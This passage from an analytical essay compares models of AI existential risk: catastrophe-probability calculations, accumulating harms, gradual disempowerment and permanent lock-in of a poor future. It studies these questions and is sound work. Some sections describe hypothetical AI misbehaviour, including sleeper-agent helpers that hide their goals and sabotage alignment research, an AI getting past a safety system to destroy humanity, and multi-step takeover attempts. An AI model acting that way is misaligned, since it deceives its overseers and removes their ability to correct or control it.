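The pessimist thinks catastrophe 6,561 times more likely than the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34.39% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist and differ by a factor of only 2.9. The paper more usefully calculates what someone must believe to be relaxed about the risk. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases,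 or the total risk will exceed 5%.

The multiplication does not require the four ways to be independent, because each figure is supposed to be the chance of success given that the earlier ways have failed. That chance is hard to estimate, and a forecaster can easily use the overall chance of success instead. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the cautious world, each way fails 10% of the time, and in the reckless world, where companies and countries race one another, each fails 90% of the time. A forecaster who uses the average failure rate of 50% for each way would calculate a 6.25% risk that all four fail. The actual risk is half of 0.01% plus half of 65.6%, or about 33%. It is higher because once the first way has failed, the world is probably the reckless one, so the second way fails 82% of the time.

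The success of one safeguard can also cause another to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. A forecaster who raised the estimated chance of oversight working without lowering the estimated chance of a ban would miss this effect.

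### Survival that is not success

Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful choice as catastrophe, but not a world that AI systems govern while leaving people free in their personal lives. The pessimist's 34% for survival may therefore include worlds in which humans have permanently lost political control, an outcome many people would call mixed at best.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes in a reply that the definition of catastrophe also leaves out wellbeing. If AI systems took most of the resources, people might survive with lives so poor that the result was as bad as extinction. Widening the definition would easily fix this. Her other objection is more damaging because it challenges the assumption that one success ends the danger. In the model, humanity is safe once AI reaches a technical plateau. But institutions that depend on many connected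 AI systems would still be using them after progress stopped, and might become steadily more fragile until a shock brought them down.

This omission affects optimists' estimates most. Suppose there is a 5% chance of eventual collapse even after a technical plateau. The strong optimist gives the plateau a 90% chance, so including the collapse raises their total risk from 0.01% to about 4.5%, or roughly 450 times as high. It adds only half a percentage point to the pessimist's 65.6%.

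Oversight faces a similar problem over long periods. A 0.1% risk of fatal failure each year adds up to a 95% chance of at least one failure over 3,000 years. Better safety methods could lower the yearly risk. If it began at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of ever failing would be only about 14%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the decline would be so steady, because new capabilities will sometimes get ahead of the methods for controlling them. This is a reasonable worry, but they are describing a long series of dangerous periods rather than one decisive event.

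### Whether weaker AI systems would help first

Much of the disagreement over whether one event will decide the outcome concerns what happens before dangerous systems arrive. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and identify the root disagreements between opposing speakers. On existential risk, 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from the failures.

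The blogger Scott Alexander sets out the hopeful case in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). An AI that could secretly invent a weapon to kill everyone, despite human resistance, would have to be far more capable than Einstein. Before such an AI exists, there should be many systems about as capable as Einstein that still do useful work for people. Millions of copies could study alignment, or prepare vaccines against a virus before a hostile AI could turn it into a weapon. They would have all the computing power, data and cooperation that people could give them, while the hostile AI would have to hide. Even if they solved nothing, their failures might frighten governments into slowing AI development.

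The help would not have to be perfect or permanent. One convincing demonstration of danger might be enough to bring about strict international rules. Trustworthy systems might also keep dangerous ones in check, despite many mistakes, if they greatly outnumbered them.

Alexander also gives the main reply, which is that some of the helpers might be sleeper agents. In his example, an AI trained to bake cakes actually values some odd crystal of sugar and fat. If it is clever, it will bake excellent cakes and wait, because people would retrain it if it made crystals. It might offer a persuasive solution that does not work when asked to solve alignment, or help a more dangerous AI when asked to defend people against it. A good sleeper agent also avoids failing in ways that people notice, so its failures would not warn them.

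The critical post *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes a further objection from Yudkowsky and Soares's online resources. They argue that solving alignment directly would require understanding intelligence much better, and that human scientists have made little progress on this in seventy years. An AI that could do it would not be a weak, safe helper. If they are right, AI becomes useful for alignment at about the same time as it becomes dangerous.

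This objection is strongest if people need one complete solution that only a genius could find, and weaker if they can check the help they get. Alexander points out that it took Newton to invent calculus, but many high-school students can use it and see that it works. Similarly, people could test a method for reading an AI's internal workings on many systems, including ones with known faults. Some errors would still slip through, as the flaw in Newton's theory of gravity did until Einstein, but a sleeper agent would find it harder to sabotage many small, testable pieces of work than one grand theory.

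The length of the helpful period matters too. Alexander suggested imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and systems able to kill everyone in the 2040s. *The Problem* is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. One commenter discussing it judged that even a three-year period of near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. That period shrinks if AI speeds up AI research. William MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that fully automating that research would fit three to five years of progress into one. A period that would last three years at today's pace would then last seven months to a year.

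### Uneven abilities

Another objection is that "powerful enough to defeat everyone" treats ability as a single quantity. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* predicts that AI abilities will stay jagged. If so, a system might be able to design a deadly virus but not run an economy. Alexander notes that if an AI killed everyone before it controlled enough robots to run the power plants, it would soon lose electricity. Unless it could invent something like self-replicating nanotechnology, it would have to wait until people had handed over most of industry.

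But uneven progress does not guarantee that the useful abilities come first. In Kokotajlo's example of AI that excels only at persuasion, they come in the wrong order. A missing ability can also hide how close the danger is. If a takeover needs ten abilities, a system with nine may look harmless until it gains the tenth. Uneven progress is therefore some reason to expect more time, but people could still fail to see the threat coming.

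### Smooth progress and sudden defeat

The last major objection is that AI improves too smoothly for a sharp break between Before and After. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defends a version of this view, assuming that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI and prepare for the next.

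There is good evidence that broad measures of ability are predictable. One study predicted models' average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model it was predicting. Individual tasks are less predictable, but researchers at Google DeepMind found only a few cases in which accuracy jumped from chance to more than 90% from one model to the next. In two of them, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of reasoning about past bets, the new model used at least about ten times as much computing power as the one before, so smaller steps might have revealed a gradual rise.

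Progress may still be uneven over time, as the same researchers stress. Suppose capability rises by one level for each tenfold increase in inputs. If inputs grow tenfold every two years, people have two years to prepare for each level. If automated research makes inputs grow tenfold every two months, people have only two months, even though the relationship between inputs and capability is unchanged. Google DeepMind hopes to keep up by using AI for safety work as well, which again raises the question of whether that AI can be trusted.

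Smooth progress in ability can also produce a sudden change in who holds power. Suppose a takeover needs 50 steps in a row to succeed, with no chance to recover from a mistake. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it would succeed 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. The researchers describe the same effect in AI tests, where a model's chance of getting each word right may rise steadily while its score for complete answers jumps. They add that people often find the smooth measure only after the jump, and that the measure that jumps may be the one that matters in practice. The jump is even more abrupt in the tipping-point model, where a tiny rise in h can flip the system.

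Gradual progress doesn't refute the view that one event decides the outcome, but it does allow for warnings. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. If progress is gradual, some system may have a 10% chance of taking over before any has a 95% chance. A commenter on the post agrees that the weaker system might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals later, and that its failure would warn people. But the commenter thinks a system that could confidently take over would still be in a new situation. Good behavior when rebellion would probably fail doesn't show how a system would behave when rebellion would almost certainly succeed.

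A failed attempt to cause a catastrophe could serve as a warning, but any such attempt might succeed. If five independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Whether humanity gets something like a second chance therefore depends on how soon it acts after the first failed attempt.

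## The view that smaller harms accumulate until society cannot recover

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without any system attempting a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the decisive hypothesis, the view that one event decides the outcome. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, none of which threatens civilisation on its own. Over time they weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

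Gradual disempowerment ends in a society that keeps functioning but that people no longer control. Like accounts in which society collapses, it depends on the claim that changes people could survive or undo one at a time can become irreversible in combination.

### How small harms could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of interdependent economic, political and military systems. AI first causes a local problem, such as a fault in one model, which spreads to whatever relies on that model. The problem may grow as it spreads, because other AI systems build on the faulty output or because its effects feed back to where it started. Each round of damage leaves society less able to correct the next. Past some threshold, even a modest disturbance causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate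 irreversibly.

If AI harms act like a rise in h in the tipping-point equation, society could look much the same as before while becoming much more fragile. A modest trigger could then push it past the tipping point.

The hypothesis also connects the usually separate debates about AI ethics and human survival. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton contrasted his worries about human survival with the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If the hypothesis is right, manipulation, surveillance and job losses could contribute to an existential catastrophe, so work on these harms also addresses existential risk.

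### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have built up by then.

The first harm is manipulation. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who have fallen for one manipulation are easier targets for the next. Insecurity has grown too. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can't tell a friend's message from an imitation. Governments expand surveillance, then expand it further when citizens resist, so public trust in government falls.

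The economy in this scenario is also unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Rival American-led and Chinese-led blocs have split world trade, and AI trading systems destabilise markets by reacting to one another. AI systems also infringe people's rights. Profiling treats some people unfairly, and constant monitoring makes many others afraid to speak, which further weakens public debate.

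Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes order harder to restore. AI faults that were minor in calmer times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

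The story's most convincing link is between lost trust and slow recovery. Repairing a power grid takes engineers, spare parts and a public that believes official instructions. Other links are weaker. The pathogens, for example, play no part in the collapse. The trigger is also severe, since an attack that left billions of people without electricity would be a disaster for even the healthiest society. A better test of the hypothesis would begin with a shock that today's world could survive, then show which earlier harms made it fatal.

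It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But interconnection explains why a collapse might spread to every country, not why it would last. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

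Sienicki and Sienicki point out that cyberattacks, misinformation, economic shocks and infrastructure failures all occur without advanced AI. Anyone arguing for accumulative risk therefore has to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed, how closely they depend on one another, or how well people can control them. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that interactions between systems can contain a disruption as well as amplify it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and gradual disempowerment, and points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

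### Why accumulation is not enough

A society can suffer repeated harms indefinitely without collapsing. Suppose it suffers equal shocks, repairs half of its accumulated damage between them, and collapses if the damage exceeds 30. With shocks of 10, the damage after each shock is 10, 15, 17.5, then 18.75. It approaches 20, the level at which the society repairs 10 between shocks and each new shock adds 10. With shocks of 16, the damage is 16, 24, 28, 30, then 31, so the fifth shock causes a collapse.

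Harms accumulate into a collapse only if they outpace recovery. In general, the damage from equal shocks levels off at the size of each shock divided by the fraction of the damage that society repairs between shocks. A society that repairs half its damage can therefore withstand equal shocks of up to 15 indefinitely.

Two of Kasirzadeh's claims would make even shocks of 10 dangerous. The first is that damage reduces society's capacity to correct itself. If the society repairs only a quarter of its damage between shocks, the fifth shock of 10 takes its damage past 30. The second is that damage spreads. Suppose two systems each suffer shocks of 10, and between shocks each repairs half its damage but takes on new damage equal to a fifth of the other's. Either system would be safe alone, but together both collapse at the seventh shock.

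The same model shows how the trigger of a collapse differs from the harms that precede it. Repeated shocks of 14 never cause a collapse by themselves, because the damage levels off at a peak of 28. But the society still has about 14 of damage left when each new shock arrives, and a single shock of 17 would then destroy it. An undamaged society would easily survive that shock, so someone who investigated only the final shock would miss most of the explanation.

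Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to help society withstand and recover from AI harms, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. That is a reason for concern, but we can't infer from it whether society repairs half or a quarter of its damage between shocks.

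The harms are also difficult to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments concentrate on vivid disasters and identifiable incidents, and so overlook harm that builds through daily use. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might reinforce a user's beliefs or habits more strongly than a social media feed does, but a test of a single conversation would not reveal this. The paper calls for studies that follow people over time and treats such effects as possibilities to investigate, which is more careful than assuming that every use adds to the damage.

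The most serious gap in Kasirzadeh's account is that she gives no value for the threshold. She suggests that setting one would require risk assessment, historical evidence, expert opinion and regular updating, and leaves the task to later work. Suppose two societies suffer repeated shocks that each add 14 units of damage, and both repair half their accumulated damage between shocks. One collapses if damage exceeds 25, the other if it exceeds 30. Damage in both reaches 14 after the first shock, 21 after the second and 24.5 after the third. The fourth shock raises it to 26.25, so the first society collapses, while the second never does. An observer with perfect records of the damage from the first three shocks could not have told which society was which.

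Without at least a plausible range for the threshold, almost any run of bad news could fit either a society nearing collapse or one that is levelling off. Kasirzadeh discusses a similar objection, that the accumulative model is too complex to make useful predictions. She answers that the real world is complex too, and that the model shows what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system, and she calls for computer simulations of how the harms interact.

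This research programme is sensible, and the monitoring could be worth paying for even if a collapse is unlikely. But Kasirzadeh also concludes that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. So far, her argument shows only that an accumulative catastrophe is possible. Estimating its probability would require comparing how fast the harms are growing with society's ability to repair them.

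### A society that no longer needs people

Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, at least by historical standards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is partly because these systems need people to function. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly consents to their rule. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. Direct controls, such as voting and consumer choice, may weaken as well.

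A worker who loses a job to AI also loses a wage, and with it some influence over what firms produce. A firm that keeps people in charge on principle will have higher costs and make decisions more slowly than its rivals, so it will either shrink or copy them. More and more of the economy might then consist of AI-run firms that supply one another.

Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way. An ideology that made its followers sick or unproductive put them at a disadvantage against other groups, which limited its spread. If AI does the productive work and creates most of the news, stories and arguments, this limit disappears, and ideas that favour giving AI more power could spread even if they are bad for people.

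A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to do so, and the same could be true of a state funded by revenue from AI. If AI also did the policing and administration, the government would no longer depend on officials who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while having less and less effect on what the government does.

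Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for political campaigns and media. Media that praise AI's judgement make voters less likely to object when AI replaces officials. A government that depends on AI revenue will be reluctant to tax or restrict the companies, which then grow richer. People normally use politics to correct the economy, or public debate to correct politics, but here both would already be affected by the same problem.

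Aligning every AI system with its operator might not prevent harms from accumulating in this way. A hundred competing firms could each have an AI that does exactly what its owners want. If all the owners asked how to cut costs, all the AIs could correctly recommend replacing the staff. If the firms followed that advice, together they would eliminate the wages that give most people their economic influence, even though every AI had served its operator. An owner who regretted this could not prevent it alone, because a firm that kept its staff would lose customers to the other 99.

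Electricity, trade and government all fail in Kasirzadeh's storm, but in gradual disempowerment they might work better than ever. Chin calls both gradual loss of control. He defines the risk by disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but illustrates it with a transition to an AI-dominated economy. The distinction matters in practice because backup power and food stockpiles would save lives after a collapse but would do nothing for people who were well fed and had no influence. The warning signs would differ too, because growth in output would be evidence against an approaching collapse but not against disempowerment.

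The threshold for gradual disempowerment is also hard to identify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, and that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list finding critical thresholds among their research priorities, along with finding ways to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

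That distinction is hard to draw even for one person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, argues that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but that it disempowers someone if, for example, it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. The study also describes how such effects on individuals could lead to the wider problem. If teams of people and AI work faster and better than people alone, competition will favour them even if their work no longer reflects human values.

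Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a simulation to estimate how long this process would take. Governments in the model spend their money and experts on whichever crisis is most visible, neglect long-term planning, and hand more decisions to AI as their own abilities decline. Within 15 to 20 years, human capacity falls too low to recover. With safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. The simulation helps show how a safeguard could delay a loss without preventing it. Its time estimates are weak evidence, however, because no government has yet worked this way, so there are no data for estimating how quickly its abilities would decline.

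### Whether aligned advisers would raise the alarm

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the best-known critique of this view, argues that people could ask aligned AI systems where society was heading. If alignment were solved, the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states could have truthful, superintelligent assistants, which would warn them that they were about to lose power. These people would have strong selfish reasons to act and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

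He also disputes the economic argument. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, although a small number of them might end up with most of the wealth. Even if AI systems could earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them.

Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that ownership and taxation depend on a state that enforces them. He also doubted that formal power would remain real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. AI-run institutions could likewise collect income on behalf of people who had no real control over it. Losing wages would also make people more vulnerable, since a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while someone who lives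 entirely on dividends or benefits cannot.

Another commenter on Davidson's essay objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent takeover followed by a series of surrenders, so it is weak evidence that rulers can lose everything without noticing.

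Culture is a harder problem for the critics. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because they will decide what sells. He also expects people to avoid copying those who let AI exploit them, because those people will visibly do badly. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He claimed that anonymous social media accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. But an owner who wants profit may let those systems promote whatever attracts attention, including ideas that the owner would reject after careful thought.

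The two also disagree about who would give the orders. Davidson imagines leaders who direct institutions and can change an AI's goals if they dislike the results. Kulveit thinks people at the top often serve the institution more than they control it. If a government's AI were aligned with the government as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If it were aligned with the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials in the first case would not foresee this.

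Advice can prevent disempowerment only if leaders receive it, believe it and can act on it. Davidson builds the strongest case he can for how these conditions might fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing, and treat anyone who objects as an enemy. Rival governments might still want an agreement, but none can check another's AI without inspecting its code and training data, and none will allow that. The few people who listen to truthful advice keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share is less than 1%.

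Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that habit may carry over to things they can't. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own staff. Those who defend the gradual disempowerment argument can point to climate change, where decades of clear scientific warnings have not produced enough action. But leaders who ignore climate warnings usually keep their own power, so the comparison is much better evidence that leaders would let other people lose influence than that they would give up their own.

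Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether keeping people in control of AI sets companies back once or slows their growth permanently. Suppose two equally large groups of companies compete, and only one insists on human control. If that group loses a tenth of its resources once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it will hold 47% of the total from then on. If its growth instead falls from 30% to 25% a year, its share drops to 31% after 20 years and to 2% after a century. Critics tend to expect a one-time loss, because an aligned AI can compete as hard as any other while leaving the final decisions to its owners. Defenders expect that people will have to check each new generation of AI, while less careful rivals skip the checks.

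Davidson gives another reason to expect the cost to fall. The threat is most distinctive if AI is slightly misaligned, so that it doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. He doubts that slight misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems could spend years on alignment research, and each improvement would make their later work more trustworthy. If they were too misaligned to do this, they might be sabotaging the research, which would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover. But he accepts that slight misalignment could persist if alignment became harder as AI systems grew more intelligent, or if companies knew how to build truthful systems and chose not to sell them.

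Davidson also thinks that because the process is slow, people could study it as it happened and respond more effectively than they could today. This would justify working on faster threats first. The argument assumes that people would notice the early losses and still have the means to reverse them, which contradicts Sahoo's model. Transferring decisions to AI would also not always be a loss. Davidson argues that an aligned AI might govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do, and that refusing to give it control could then be a grave mistake.

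Davidson mainly criticizes the claim that everyone would lose power. He finds it much more plausible that the same economic and political pressures would disempower most people but leave a small group of owners and officials in control, even if nobody in that group had set out to seize power. People outside the group would have no leverage through their work or their votes, so it might make little difference to them whether the group was still in control.

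## The view that humanity may survive and still lock in a poor future

Permanent rule by a small group is one of many futures in which humanity survives and AI does what its owners want, but most of the future's potential value is still lost. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought think that preventing such futures deserves roughly as much effort as preventing extinction and AI takeover. They believe that futures without a catastrophe differ enormously in value, and that events this century may determine which one comes about.

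### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the long-run future as roughly the chance that we survive this century times the expected value of the future if we do. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. Surviving means avoiding any event that almost guarantees a future with a value within 0.001 of zero, so an AI takeover that left nothing of value would count as a failure to survive.

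Suppose the chance of surviving is 0.8 and the value if we survive is 0.1, so the product is 0.08. Raising the chance of surviving to 0.9 lifts the product to 0.09. Raising the value to 0.2 instead lifts it to 0.16, a gain eight times as large. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes these starting figures as close to his own views. On these numbers, eliminating every risk of catastrophe would do only as much good as raising the value from 0.1 to 0.125.

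Scoring a future at 0.1 means that getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Such a future need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the series' essays with MacAskill, stresses that its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Many people would find the gamble appalling, and they should give the future a higher score. At a score of 0.8, ensuring survival would add as much value as making the surviving future as good as feasible, and above 0.8 survival is the larger problem.

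The multiplication doesn't account for how hard it is to make each change. Raising the chance of surviving by one percentage point would add 0.001 to the product, the same as raising the value by an eighth of a point. So effort should go to survival if it would move the value less than an eighth as far as it would move the chance of surviving. Forethought roughly guesses that improving the value is 10 to 100 times harder but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, and treats the two as roughly cancelling. MacAskill calls the difficulty of the work the strongest argument against his position.

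There are good reasons to expect that steering a surviving humanity away from a poor future will be hard. People already want to stay alive, and the figures that the US government uses to value a life imply that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Few people, if any, care that much about dividing distant galaxies fairly. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, whereas rules on the rights of AI systems need governments to agree. The work may also come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Forethought replies that work on preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it. That shows a neglected field can grow, but it doesn't show that the field has made progress on its problem.

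The model also assumes the two factors are independent, but the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also be the worst run. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.1. But someone who prevents a catastrophe that was about to happen has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 0.019 on average. Preventing it therefore does about a fifth as much good as it would if the factors were independent. This assumes the saved world stays badly run, but a near miss might frighten people into governing it better.

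### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

The low score for surviving futures rests on the claim that even a rich and peaceful world could fall far short of the best possible, which most people would not expect. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live at peace, do almost anything they like, and have restored the natural world. The paper then lists flaws that the inhabitants might never notice. Digital minds might have far worse lives than they could have had. The law might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. People might design their descendants for constant bliss and leave out friendship and understanding, or favour friendship and understanding when bliss was what mattered.

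Moorhouse and MacAskill take no position on which of these choices are right, but argue that people often have no safe option, because what one moral view requires is a disaster according to another. Most past societies practised slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see clearly that these were wrong. A society that ended poverty and war could still be making an equally serious moral mistake without recognising it.

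A single flaw does the most damage if a future's value is the product of its components. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on several independent factors, and its value is those scores multiplied together. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and the top 0.1% are worth at least 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 7% as much as one at that threshold.

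Other assumptions give much higher figures. If a future's value were the mean of its five scores, the average future would be 58% as valuable as a very good one. If the scores still multiplied but always rose and fell together, because a wise society tends to get everything right, the figure would be 17%. Multiplication is plausible for some factors, since a civilisation of machines that feel nothing might be worth nothing, whatever it achieved. It is less plausible for others, because a society with wonderful friendships and dull art would still have much of value.

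Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what follows if value rises in proportion to the resources that people turn into good lives. A perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even a society that filled all those galaxies would fall short unless it used most of them in almost exactly the best way, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

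A view on which value has a ceiling seems to avoid this, because a modest civilisation might get close to the ceiling. But the view also has to count bad things. Suppose it totals good and bad separately, treats them alike, and puts one star system of good lives halfway to the ceiling. Then one star system of miserable lives does equally great damage, even in a civilisation that has filled billions of galaxies with happiness. If the view instead subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling, good futures become easier to reach, but small additions can matter oddly much. A million galaxies of joy and a million of misery could cancel out exactly, and adding a single happy star system would make that universe mostly great.

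These arguments will persuade people who already think value adds up across galaxies. Others may reasonably trust their judgement that the common-sense utopia is close to ideal over any theory on which it has almost no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitive, because it implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful.

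The main objection is that people may still hit the target even though it is narrow. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the arrangements that work. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might aim for the best futures in the same way. With superintelligent advisers, they could correct factual mistakes and reflect on ethics far more deeply than anyone has. If they still disagreed, they could trade. For example, if one group wanted a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and another wanted as many happy beings as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second everything else, and each would get nearly all it wanted.

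Forethought expects only partial success from either agreement on what is best or trade between groups with different goals. People agree today on goods such as health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. As technology lets them pursue their ultimate goals directly, they may discover that those goals differ. They may also learn what is best and not care enough to do it. Trade works badly between groups that both want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, and it invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract resources from someone who does. If a few such threats were carried out, they could cancel much of the good that trade had done.

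In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10% after considering the case for convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are judgements, but the size of the change shows how much depends on whether people will be free to reflect and bargain.

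A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asks why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss, and would rather keep improving society and settle for a very good and resilient future. MacAskill's practical aim is fairly close to this. He wants to reach what he calls viatopia, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. People can work towards viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like.

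### How a future could become permanent

A poor future is more worrying if later generations can't improve it, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that they may lose the chance. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot, so centuries of upheaval don't show that upheaval will continue. Past events can have permanent effects if they lead to a state that can't be reversed, and each of the mechanisms MacAskill describes would remove some of the ways societies have changed.

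**AI-enforced institutions.** Suppose a dominant government wants its constitution to last forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It would then let the AGI run the state, or build every police and military AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning was unclear. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

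Copying protects data well against random damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. But voting fails if every copy changes in the same way. AI systems have to learn in order to apply an old constitution to new inventions, and learning might shift their goals, as it does in people. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several fresh copies of the original, describing the situation to them in different ways, and comparing their verdicts. If some argument reliably changed their goals, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress, which would secure its values but result in what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

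For this mechanism to work, someone must know how to align AI of roughly human ability, the checks must catch any drift in its goals, and no rival can be strong enough to destroy the institution. Nobody can yet align such AI reliably. But a dominant government would have an easier task than today's companies because it could ban competing systems and take as long as it needed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that such an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure about alignment and drift. They argue that the institution is feasible without claiming that anyone will build it. Without a dominant power, two countries could have AGI enforce a permanent treaty, but each would have to verify what the other's police and military AI would do.

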